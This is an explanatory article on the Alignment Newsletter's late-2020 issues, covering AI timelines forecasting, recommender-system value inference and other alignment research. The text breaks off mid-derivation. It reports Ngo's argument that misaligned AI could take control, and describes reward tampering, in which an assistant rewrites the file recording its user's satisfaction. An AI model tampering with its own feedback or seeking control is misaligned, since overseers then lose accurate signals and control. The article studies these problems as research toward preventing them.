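# The Alignment Newsletter, October to December 2020

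## How the newsletter worked and what the twelve issues covered

The Alignment Newsletter was a mostly weekly digest of research on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Rohin Shah started it in 2018, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. It grew out of weekly emails he wrote for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group there. The first issue went to Shah and one test recipient on 9 April 2018, and a year later he had 889 subscribers, according to his *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective* (2019). By the spring of 2021 he had 2,443 subscribers, about 39% of whom opened a typical issue. Shah's index of the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), on the discussion site LessWrong, runs to issue #173, which My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates to July 2022. Issues #120 to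 #131 appeared in the last quarter of 2020.

### Authors, format and selection

Shah wrote most of the newsletter. In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* announced a team of eight active summarizers who could choose to be paid, a formal application process for new ones, and a publisher, Georg Arndt, who took over that job from Shah. The arrangement returned the newsletter to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues. Most of the recruits wrote a fair number of summaries and then stopped, and by 2021 more than half of the nine possible contributors no longer wrote any. Among those still writing in late 2020, Asya Bergal covered scaling and forecasting in #125, Flo covered reinforcement learning in #124 and #125, and a contributor who signed as Zach covered imitation learning in #124.

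A normal issue opened with one or more highlights, the items Shah most wanted researchers to know about. Shorter items followed under topical headings such as "Learning human intent", "Verification" or "Forecasting", then a section on progress in AI generally, and sometimes news. Each item gave the work's title and authors, the summarizer's name, a summary, and often a separate paragraph headed with the summarizer's name and the word "opinion". This layout let readers tell the summary of a paper from the summarizer's judgment of it. It also allowed for disagreement, since more than one person could give an opinion on a paper, as Bergal and Shah did in Alignment Newsletter #125. Robert Miles recorded an audio version, and a public spreadsheet held every summary the newsletter had published.

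Shah changed employers during the quarter, probably around the start of November 2020. Issues #121, #123 and #124 carry no notice about his job, while #125 opens with a statement that he works at DeepMind and that the newsletter represents his personal views. The EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry also records his move from Berkeley to DeepMind but gives no date.

The summaries had also changed by then. Many early ones were what Shah called advertisements, which stated the problem and the result so that readers could decide whether to open the paper. Over time he wrote more explanations, which also taught the idea behind the result, defined the jargon and gave examples. Some issues covered a single work, as two did this quarter (#121 and #127). As a result, Shah summarized fewer articles per issue than he had two years earlier, even though the field was producing more. He chose them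 partly by how well they fitted his understanding of alignment, which had settled by about mid-2019.

Shah therefore told readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He wrote that he often misjudged a paper's importance even by his own standards, and that his opinion of a paper that had not excited him almost always rose after he talked to its authors. He also selected papers for what other researchers would gain from hearing about them, not for their usefulness to the world, so steady progress on a known problem might matter a great deal and still not be news. In Alignment Newsletter #123, he highlighted a paper on recommender systems even though he said he did not think it very relevant to superintelligent AI, the newsletter's declared topic. He included it because it was novel and tackled something like the alignment problem in systems that companies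 already used. A paper's absence is thus weak evidence of what Shah thought of it, and the signed opinions are a much better guide to his views than the choice of items.

### Some terms the issues took for granted

The newsletter's readers knew some machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers run it on examples and compute a number, the loss, that measures how badly it predicts the data. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its loss on one word is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, which is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 2.3 if it was one tenth. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to lower the loss, shifts all the parameters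 slightly that way, and repeats the process with new examples. Nobody writes the finished network's behaviour by hand, and researchers in a field called interpretability try to work out what it computes internally.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and compute is the total number of FLOP used or available. Researchers count the compute for training a model separately from the compute for inference, which means running the trained model. According to an estimate in Alignment Newsletter #121, the final training run for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million.

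Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because the agent is given a score but never shown the correct action, the choice of reward largely determines what it learns to do. If the reward leaves out something people care about, the rest of training will not correct the omission. Much of the alignment research of 2020 started from this difficulty.

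### The twelve issues

| Issue | Main subject |
|---|---|
| #120 | Brian Christian's book on the intellectual roots of alignment |
| #121 | Ajeya Cotra's draft report on when to expect transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution |
| #122 | Richard Ngo's argument that advanced AI might threaten human existence |
| #123 | A method by Smitha Milli and co-authors for inferring what users of a recommender system value |
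| #124 | Safe exploration in RL through shielding |
| #125 | How loss falls with compute for models of images, video and mathematics as well as text |
| #126 | A training method that removes an incentive for agents to tamper with their own feedback |
| #127 | Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames |
| #128 | Priorities for research on existential safety |
| #129 | An explanation of double descent, a puzzling pattern in how test error changes with model size |
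| #130 | A new podcast and two reviews of the field |
| #131 | A formal argument about what happens to attributes that a utility function ignores |

The quarter began with Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which starts from problems already visible in machine learning, follows ideas such as curiosity through behavioural psychology, neuroscience and computer science, and turns to alignment itself in its last part, "Normativity". Shah posted a long summary with quotations and said the next newsletter would have a version without them. One lesson he drew from the fifth chapter is that writing down a reward may achieve almost nothing, because training a competent agent often also takes shaping rewards, which are given for steps in the right direction, or a curriculum that leads up to the hard task.

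In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), covered in #122, Ngo tries to make the case for AI risk without taking any earlier claim for granted. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform a wide range of tasks rather than a few. He says existing arguments dissatisfied him because the early ones predate modern machine learning and the recent ones were scattered and brief. The report is roughly 15,000 words long and is written for people who know the basics of machine learning.

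1. Some systems learn only the tasks they train on. Others, with humans as the main example and the language model GPT-3 as an early artificial one, acquire general skills and apply them to new tasks after little practice. Work with scarce data, such as running a company, seems to need general skills.
2. Once an AI reaches human level it can go further. People can copy it and let the copies work together, its size has no biological limit, and its makers understand how it came about much better than anyone understands human evolution, which makes it easier to improve.
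3. Such systems may pursue large-scale goals. Ngo found the formal definitions of goal-directedness unhelpful and listed traits instead, among them planning, self-awareness and sensitivity to distant consequences. Training an AI to do intellectual work may well produce these traits.
4. The goals may conflict with human ones, because good behaviour is hard to identify, human values are complex, and training data rarely distinguishes between several goals that would explain the same behaviour.
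5. Misaligned systems could then take control. How likely that is depends on the speed of progress, on how well people understand and constrain the systems, and on whether humanity can coordinate.

The third step is the least secure. It was hard to say whether the training methods of 2020 would lead to such traits, and Ngo offered a reason to expect it but no evidence that it happens. Shah thought the sequence was a good updated case for AI risk. He would have made somewhat different points, but he thought Ngo's were enough to show that humanity had work to do.

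Safe exploration, the subject of #124, is a narrower problem. An RL agent learns by trying actions, and on a real robot some of them do damage. Researchers in formal verification, which proves properties of programs, often compute a set of safe states and actions in advance and use a shield, which substitutes a safe action whenever the agent is about to do something unsafe. A shield that covers every possible state is hard to compute and tends to forbid too much. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) instead computed a shield for one policy at a time, since any single policy visits only a small part of the state space.

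The REVEL system starts with a simple hand-written policy g and a set of safe states φ. The set contains every possible starting state, and a proof shows that g never leaves it, even under the worst behavior that a given model of the environment allows. A neural network chooses the action whenever its choice is certain to keep the agent inside φ; otherwise g does. REVEL trains the network a little, converts the combined policy back into a simple one, proves a new safe set for it, and repeats. In simple control tasks, the agents reached high reward without any safety violations, according to Alignment Newsletter #124. The proof depends on the environment model, which someone has to supply. Shah liked that the safe set and the simple policy are updated as the agent learns, because he thinks machine learning scales so well partly by ignoring nearly all possible inputs. He thought the real difficulty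 for alignment was that specifications are too fuzzy to write down, and he suggested that human feedback might extend the safe set over time.

Anderson and colleagues took the boundary between the agent and its environment as given. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the only topic of #127, allow that boundary to be chosen in different ways. In a football match, for example, the agent can be the whole team, or it can be one player, with the team-mates as part of the environment. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pairing of an element of A with an element of E.

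In an example from Alignment Newsletter #127, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and W distinguishes only between a press and no press. As a team they control the outcome, since together they can either ensure a press or prevent one. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment, so she can ensure a press but cannot prevent one. The theory also defines observation. An agent observes a property P if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has the option "a if P holds, otherwise b". The environment alone must determine whether P holds, so the agent cannot observe anything its own choice affects. People in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, but Shah knew of no earlier formalization that did this nicely. He also noted that the theory does not provide a way to look at a neural network and find agents in it.

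Issue #128 was about which research to do. According to its title, it ranks work on AI existential safety by how far the work can serve the demands of governance. The ranking is very probably Andrew Critch's. Earlier in 2020, Critch had objected to the name "AI safety" because it also covers problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. "Existential safety" covers only threats to humanity's survival.

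### The year-end reviews and AXRP

In Alignment Newsletter #130, Shah recommended two reviews of the field that did not depend on his own selection of work. The *2020 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, by a writer using the name Larks, was the latest in an annual series. It covers work from December 2019 to November 2020 for people who want to donate to an alignment organization, so it summarizes the papers each organization produced and compares them with its budget and room for more funding. Shah described it as "a stark demonstration of how much work doesn't get covered" in his newsletter. He concentrated on technical alignment, with some governance and general AI progress, whereas Larks included many organizations that work on existential risk more broadly.

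A year earlier, Shah had followed Larks's review with his own overview, meant to help readers form their own view of the subject rather than choose a charity. He did not expect to write another in 2020, partly because he thought the earlier one still described the discussion quite well.

The other review was the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* by Jess Riedel and co-authors. They tried to include every paper from 2016 to 2020 that was motivated by safety and came from an organization with a significant focus on safety. They also included blog posts and some older material, which they did not claim to cover as completely, and published an analysis of the database. Shah recommended it to anyone who wanted to know which people and organizations made up the field, which his own summaries mostly didn't cover.

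The same issue covers Luke Muehlhauser's account of how Open Philanthropy, a large funder, saw AI governance. He explained that for most intermediate goals, it was unclear whether reaching them would help or harm. Stricter safety rules in the United States and Europe, for example, might shift AI development to countries with lower standards. Betting on a few big successes makes little sense when the possible gains and losses cancel out, so Open Philanthropy had mostly funded work that looked neutral at worst, such as research on which goals are worth pursuing and training for people in the field.

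The first highlight of #130 was AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, in which Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their papers. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) is an interview with Cotra about the report from #121. The interview is available only as a transcript because the recording failed. The podcast outlasted the newsletter, and episode 32, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, came out in 2024.

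Three episodes were out by the time of #130. In the first, Adam Gleave discussed an experiment in which he and his co-authors trained a simulated goalkeeper to twitch in a random-looking way that made the opposing kicker fail even to kick the ball towards the goal. The result suggests that agents trained by RL can't simply be ranked by competence, since policy A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. Gleave wanted better testing, because RL had advanced without the theoretical guarantees that engineers have in control theory and without comparable testing practices to replace them.

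Shah was the second guest, and he and Filan discussed what kind of AI people should want. Shah argued for systems that try to help their users and find out what the users care about. Filan preferred to give a very capable system a well-defined task, such as building a thriving city. He said such a task lets researchers tell whether they are succeeding and raise the difficulty as the systems improve. In the newsletter, Shah conceded that he had been talking past Filan on both points. He agreed that individual systems should specialize, in financial advice for example, and clarified that he hoped for general techniques that make each specialized system try to be helpful. He still disagreed with Filan's further claim that a good city is easier to judge than an improved life, since people can tell good personal assistants from bad ones.

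In the third episode, Critch spoke about negotiable reinforcement learning, the problem of building one AI for several people who disagree about the facts. If the people have the same beliefs, a theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that any reasonable compromise maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Critch's paper extends this to people with different beliefs. If a policy can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, with each judging by their own beliefs, it still maximizes a weighted sum, but the weights shift over time towards the people whose beliefs predicted events better. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gives an event a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If the event happens, the first person's weight becomes three times the second's. Both accept this arrangement beforehand because each expects to be right. Critch thought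 it unfair that the person who is wrong ends up worse off, and he hoped the result would prompt more research on how people with different beliefs can share control of an AI system.

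## Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong and asked for feedback. She had spent most of her effort on the structure of the model and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Shah summarized the report in issue #121 in October, using the figures from the version he had read.

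Cotra's model estimates, for each year, the probability that someone could afford, and would be willing to pay for, the compute to train a transformative AI model. It assumes that a trained neural network that uses about as much computation as a human brain would probably be transformative. Quantities taken from biology in this way are called biological anchors.

### From a brain to a training run

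Cotra imagined rerunning evolution after replacing every neuron in every animal with a set of simple arithmetic units, and asked how many units each neuron would need for human-level intelligence to appear on a similar timescale. She drew on Joe Carlsmith's report on brain computation to estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second, with a median of 10^15 and a long tail of higher values.

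That figure can't be used directly as the computation a network needs, because it ignores progress in algorithms. The same estimate made in 1980 would also have been 10^15, despite the forty years of better algorithms that followed. Cotra therefore had to judge how the algorithms of 2020 compared with the brain, and she had little evidence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had found that man-made devices tend to be 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient than their natural counterparts. AlphaStar uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, and Cotra thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. She also guessed that a model good at most tasks people do today could manage with about a tenth of the computation, since evolution had to equip people for much else. Weighing all this by intuition, she raised the median tenfold to 10^16 FLOP per second and made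 the distribution much wider.

If the network runs 0.1 to 10 times per second and each parameter uses 1 to 100 FLOP per run, then 10^16 FLOP per second corresponds to between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra's median was 3 × 10^14.

The amount of training data follows from a power law, D = K·P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants. Many theoretical results imply that α is 1, so that a network twice the size needs twice the data. A scaling-law paper on language models suggested 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* suggested 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to the language-model paper because it addressed her question of how much data a model needs to reach a target accuracy. Her median for α was 0.8, which means that doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times the data. With K estimated from existing language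 models, the law gives about 10^13 data points.

For a language model, a data point is about one word and takes about a second of subjective time. An RL agent may act for much longer before it gets any meaningful feedback, so Cotra counted one effective horizon, H, as one data point. H is the shorter of the task's length and 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, for example, H is at most 100 steps. Multiplying 10^16 FLOP per second by 10^13 data points of H seconds each gives H × 10^29 FLOP. Cotra's distributions centred on H × 10^30 FLOP, and Shah suspected the estimates differed because he had multiplied medians while she had combined whole distributions.

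H is the least certain number in the model. It could be one second if training resembles language modelling, or 10^9 seconds, about 32 years, if the AI has to learn from something like whole scientific careers. Cotra split this range into three anchors and added three more that don't start from a brain-sized network.

| Anchor | Basis | Training compute with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
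| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 1 to 10^3 seconds | 10^30 to 10^33 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 10^33 to 10^36 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H from 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, matching the information in the human genome, with H from 1 to 32 years | Slightly above the short-horizon anchor | 10% |
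| Lifetime | All the computation one brain does in 32 years | 10^24 FLOP before an upward adjustment | 5% |
| Evolution | All the computation animal brains did over evolutionary history | About 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | | | 10% |

Each weight is the probability that its path needs the least compute of those that would work. Cotra regarded the long horizon as a conservative default, since researchers could simply train on long tasks, but she expected them to find a method that needs less compute. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it requires only about ten times AlphaStar's compute before the adjustment. If it were right, transformative AI would have been close or already possible in 2020, yet neural networks then had few major economic uses.

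### Three trends and a median of 2052

The compute requirement falls as algorithms improve, and the compute a company can buy grows as prices fall and budgets rise. Cotra modelled each trend as steady improvement that eventually levels off.

Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had compared image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 classifier halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize the training of a model nobody has trained. She also assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025 and the low hundreds of billions by 2040, doubling every two years. She capped spending at 1%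 of the largest country's GDP, based on US spending on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

As an illustration, here is the calculation for 2040 with single middle values in place of Cotra's distributions. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP for $1 million comes to 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Twenty years contain eight doublings of 2.5 years, a factor of 256, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 2040. A budget of $200 billion then buys about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. If the compute requirement also halves every 2.5 years, it falls by the same factor of 256:

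- The middle of the short-horizon range, with H at about 30 seconds, needs 3 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and 1.2 × 10^29 in 2040. The budget covers this about 40 times over.
- The middle of the medium-horizon range, with H at about 30,000 seconds, needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and 1.2 × 10^32 in 2040. This is about 24 times more than the budget buys.

The border between the two ranges, 1,000 seconds, corresponds to 4 × 10^30 FLOP, which is just affordable. If compute kept getting cheaper and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, the middle of the medium range would become affordable about six years later, even with no further growth in spending.

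Cotra's full calculation gave a median of 2052 for the year when somebody could and would pay for the training run. Transformative AI might come later, for example if data or suitable training environments ran short or if regulation stalled research. It might come earlier if someone found a cheaper way to build it, or if a model with very uneven abilities proved transformative before one with a human-like profile. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She thought plausible assumptions could move it anywhere between 2040 and 2080.

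### Shah's version

Shah adopted the output of Cotra's spreadsheet as his own timeline, after making four changes that partly offset one another. He said he rarely found a quantitative model compelling enough to do this. His median was about 2055.

He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that researchers would find a type of model with so few parameters, and he didn't expect the usual scaling laws to hold if they did. He also moved weight towards shorter horizons, putting 30% on short, 40% on medium and 10% on long. He thought a scientist would take far less than a full working year to produce the equivalent of one data point, and argued that even a full year would be about 2,000 hours, or 7 × 10^6 seconds, which is near the bottom of the long range.

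His other two changes pushed the date back. He read Cotra's spending forecasts as closer to upper limits than to predictions. If a whole project cost ten times its final training run, a $1 billion run in 2025 would mean a $10 billion project, or about 10% of Google's research and development budget over four years. Shah didn't rule that out, but it would not have been his median. The evidence since then is mixed. Total spending on AI has grown at close to the rate Cotra assumed, but the total doesn't show how much a single run cost. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from 2025, took somewhat over 10^26 FLOP to train, according to an estimate attributed to the research group Epoch AI. At the price Cotra's trend implies for that year, this would have cost $250 million or a little more. That favours Shah, although other runs that year may have cost more.

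Shah also added obstacles that he thought the report had underrated, including public backlash and the need to make models aligned and reliable before anyone could profit from them. With only this change, he would have put the median at 2055 or 2060. A reader objected that a trading firm could profit from an unaligned system as long as it limited the money at risk. Shah replied that he was talking about transformative systems, whose possible harm almost certainly has no such limit, and that he didn't see how a trading algorithm could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

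### How the forecast has fared

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 20 October 2025, she said that AI able to beat the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. The interview is available as *It's Crunch Time* from Cognitive Revolution.

She has since grown less confident that it will take even that long. In January 2026, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she considered some of her January predictions much too conservative. She had expected that by December the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A February model could already do this for tasks of roughly 12 hours, and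 she now guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept the 10% figure for full automation but thought it much more likely within three to five years.

Her most recent post on the subject, from November 2026, is *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It discusses a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Cotra now works there but did not work on the report. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Progress depends on compute as well as researchers' ideas, and testing ideas also takes compute, so Cotra calculated that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, perhaps by about ten. She wrote that a naive reading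 implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. METR redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) called the case for shorter timelines "pretty clear". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Ege Erdil is more cautious, with a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). That is also the earliest median Cotra considered plausible in 2020, though she was forecasting transformative AI, which is a different milestone.

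The 2050 forecast could still be right, since transformative AI has not arrived and later forecasts can be wrong too, but several of its inputs can now be checked. Scott Alexander checked them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch data with a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. The Epoch figure is 10.7. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

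Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is 3.0. The rest came from physical compute, which grew faster than she assumed. Cotra had written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She slowed down the image-classifier trend, which made the error worse, but the unadjusted trend of about 1.7 times a year would also have been far too low. Alexander explains that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains, and that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

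### The dispute over the method

Alexander thinks the method is good and that its main problem was one bad input. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had rejected the method itself in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, quoted Yudkowsky's objections at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). Yudkowsky mainly argued that the first AGI would probably come from a method nobody yet knew, which would use computation so differently that estimates based on brains and current training methods would not apply. He thought Cotra was repeating the mistake of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. He also noted that her median was thirty years away, as AI forecasts always are according to an old joke known as Platt's Law.

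Karnofsky replied that Cotra had allowed for unknown methods. He treated the date when the brute-force route becomes affordable as a soft upper limit, because somebody may then build transformative AI by that route or any cheaper one. Yudkowsky doubted this limit because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. In response to Platt's Law, Karnofsky said that his own median was forty years away and that he knew people who had drawn medians of fifteen years or less from the same report. He also thought Moravec's forecast had been impressively good for its time.

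Karnofsky set out the bounds he drew from the model in a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He meant the 10% figure to guard against dismissing AI, and it looks sound now. But he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, and many of the forecasters who follow the subject most closely now do. The model was more useful for showing that transformative AI might come soon than for ruling out its arrival very soon.

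Yudkowsky had also argued that transformative AI would come sooner than Cotra expected, because either deep learning would produce it quickly or someone would invent a new paradigm before the 2050s. Alexander considers this argument basically right, although no new paradigm has appeared and progress so far has come from deep learning. He acknowledges one break in the trend, around 2024, when companies began to let AI models compute for longer while answering a question, but he considers it too small to count as a new paradigm or to explain much of the error in Cotra's model.

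A rebuttal on LessWrong the same month argues that extra computation at the time of use explains much of the recent speed-up, and that it changed the relationship between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. The author estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the last. One commenter answered that computation at the time of use soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Alexander's account fits the Epoch data well, but those data measure the inputs to training and can't be used to determine how much of the progress came from elsewhere.

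The rebuttal's other argument is about averaging. Rough estimates work when each factor is off by a little, because errors in different directions partly cancel. They fail when one factor has no connection to the answer, and the rebuttal argues that the evolution anchor is such a case, since more than 90% of its computation took place in nematode worms. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors balance each other, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The rebuttal treats the worms as a reason to distrust the process that produced the other anchors as well.

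The model's flexibility is a further problem. One reader recalled entering his own values in Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020 and getting a median of about 2030. Another replied that if the same method could just as easily give 2030 or 2050, the user's intuition was determining the result. The first reader said that, in his case, working with the model had changed his intuitions instead.

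## Learning what people want: three papers on feedback and proxy objectives

Cotra forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative model. What developers should train it to pursue is a separate problem, and three papers the newsletter highlighted in the same quarter each address part of it. Developers can rarely measure what people want, so they train on a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out. The papers cover building a better proxy from users' behaviour, agents that interfere with the feedback they learn from, and the harm an incomplete proxy can do.

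### Inferring value on Twitter

Most recommender systems choose posts by predicting engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. But people also reply out of anger and watch videos they can't resist but don't value. A designer can give a like more weight than a click, but has no principled way to choose the weights. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treated the value of a post as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not. They estimated the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did with the post, and proposed that recommenders optimize for that probability instead of engagement.

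Nobody observes V, so behaviour alone can't show how often people like posts they don't value. The method therefore needs an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to V the designer already knows. Twitter users could press "See less often" on a notification, and Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody who valued a notification would do so. Likes would have been a worse anchor, because people also like a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

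An example with invented rates shows how the anchor works. Suppose users press the button on 2% of the notifications that they clicked on but did not value. If they press it on only 0.2% of those they clicked on and replied to, then they did not value about a tenth of the notifications with replies, and valued the other 90%. The same calculation works for every other recorded behaviour, so one rare signal can calibrate all of them. It assumes that replying affects button presses only through value, and that a press carries the same information about value whatever the user did beforehand.

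The 2% in this example can't be observed directly either, so the team estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They called this a heuristic that should be used with care, because an algorithm built to attract clicks will raise clicks for reasons other than value.

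They fitted the model to three days of data on recommended notifications. At first they included only the dependencies that Twitter's interface imposed. Users did not have to open a notification before pressing "See less often", so this version had no link from clicks to the button. In practice people often opened a notification before pressing it, and the model wrongly counted those clicks as evidence against value. Adding the link changed the results a great deal. Without any behavioural evidence, the model gives a notification a 0.5 probability of being valued.

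| What the user did | Probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Liked | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stayed over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The full model also captured combinations that fixed weights would miss. A long session in the app was much stronger evidence of value if the user had entered through the notification (0.906) than if they were already in the app (0.641).

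These numbers are plausible, but the team did not test them in any other way. It refused to judge the model by engagement and did not ask users what they valued. Rohin Shah wrote in #123 that the paper might have made substantial progress on aligning the recommenders of the day. He was wary of the network of dependencies, because one missing link had reversed the meaning of a click, and he suggested adding many more links among the ordinary behaviours. More links would not help with the behaviours that lead to the anchor, because each of those needs the rough comparison with random notifications. He also doubted the method's relevance to superintelligent AI, because it relies on the anchor and designers of more general systems may have no such button.

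Milli, Carroll and colleagues later asked users directly in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked whether the user wanted to see more like each one. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, then, there was a gap between engagement and value, as the 2020 paper had assumed.

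Asking people also has drawbacks. When the team re-ranked the same twenty or so tweets by users' answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform might do better because it could choose from far more than twenty tweets.

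Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same site after it became X. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15), which was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

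Replies may be part of the reason. Both groups liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to hardly fitted those values at all, and the ones Democrats replied to went slightly against theirs. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more, though they have not tested this causally and had engagement data from only 149 people. The finding casts some doubt on the 2020 model, which treated a reply as nearly as good a sign of value as a like, but the comparison is loose because that model covered notifications, not the main feed.

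### Decoupled approval

A better measure of value doesn't help much if the AI can alter the measurement. Researchers call it tampering, or wireheading, when an agent raises the recorded feedback by interfering with how it is produced instead of doing the task. Rohin Shah gave the example of a personal assistant that asks its user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file and learns from the file. Ordinary RL would reward the assistant for rewriting the file.

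Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a small change to the training algorithm. A supervisor scores actions by how good they are in the long run, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now, and the discount factor γ can be zero. In ordinary training, the supervisor scores the action that the agent has just taken, which may already have corrupted the score. Decoupled approval separates the two:

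1. In state s, the agent draws an action a and a query k independently from its policy π.
2. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. The supervisor scores k, giving it approval δ(s, k). The agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), where c(s′) is whatever corruption the new state adds.
4. The training program moves the policy's parameters by α · [δ(s, k) + c(s′)] · ∇log π(k|s), where α is a small step size and ∇log π(k|s) is the direction that makes k more likely.

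A high score thus makes the query more likely in future, whatever the agent actually did. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

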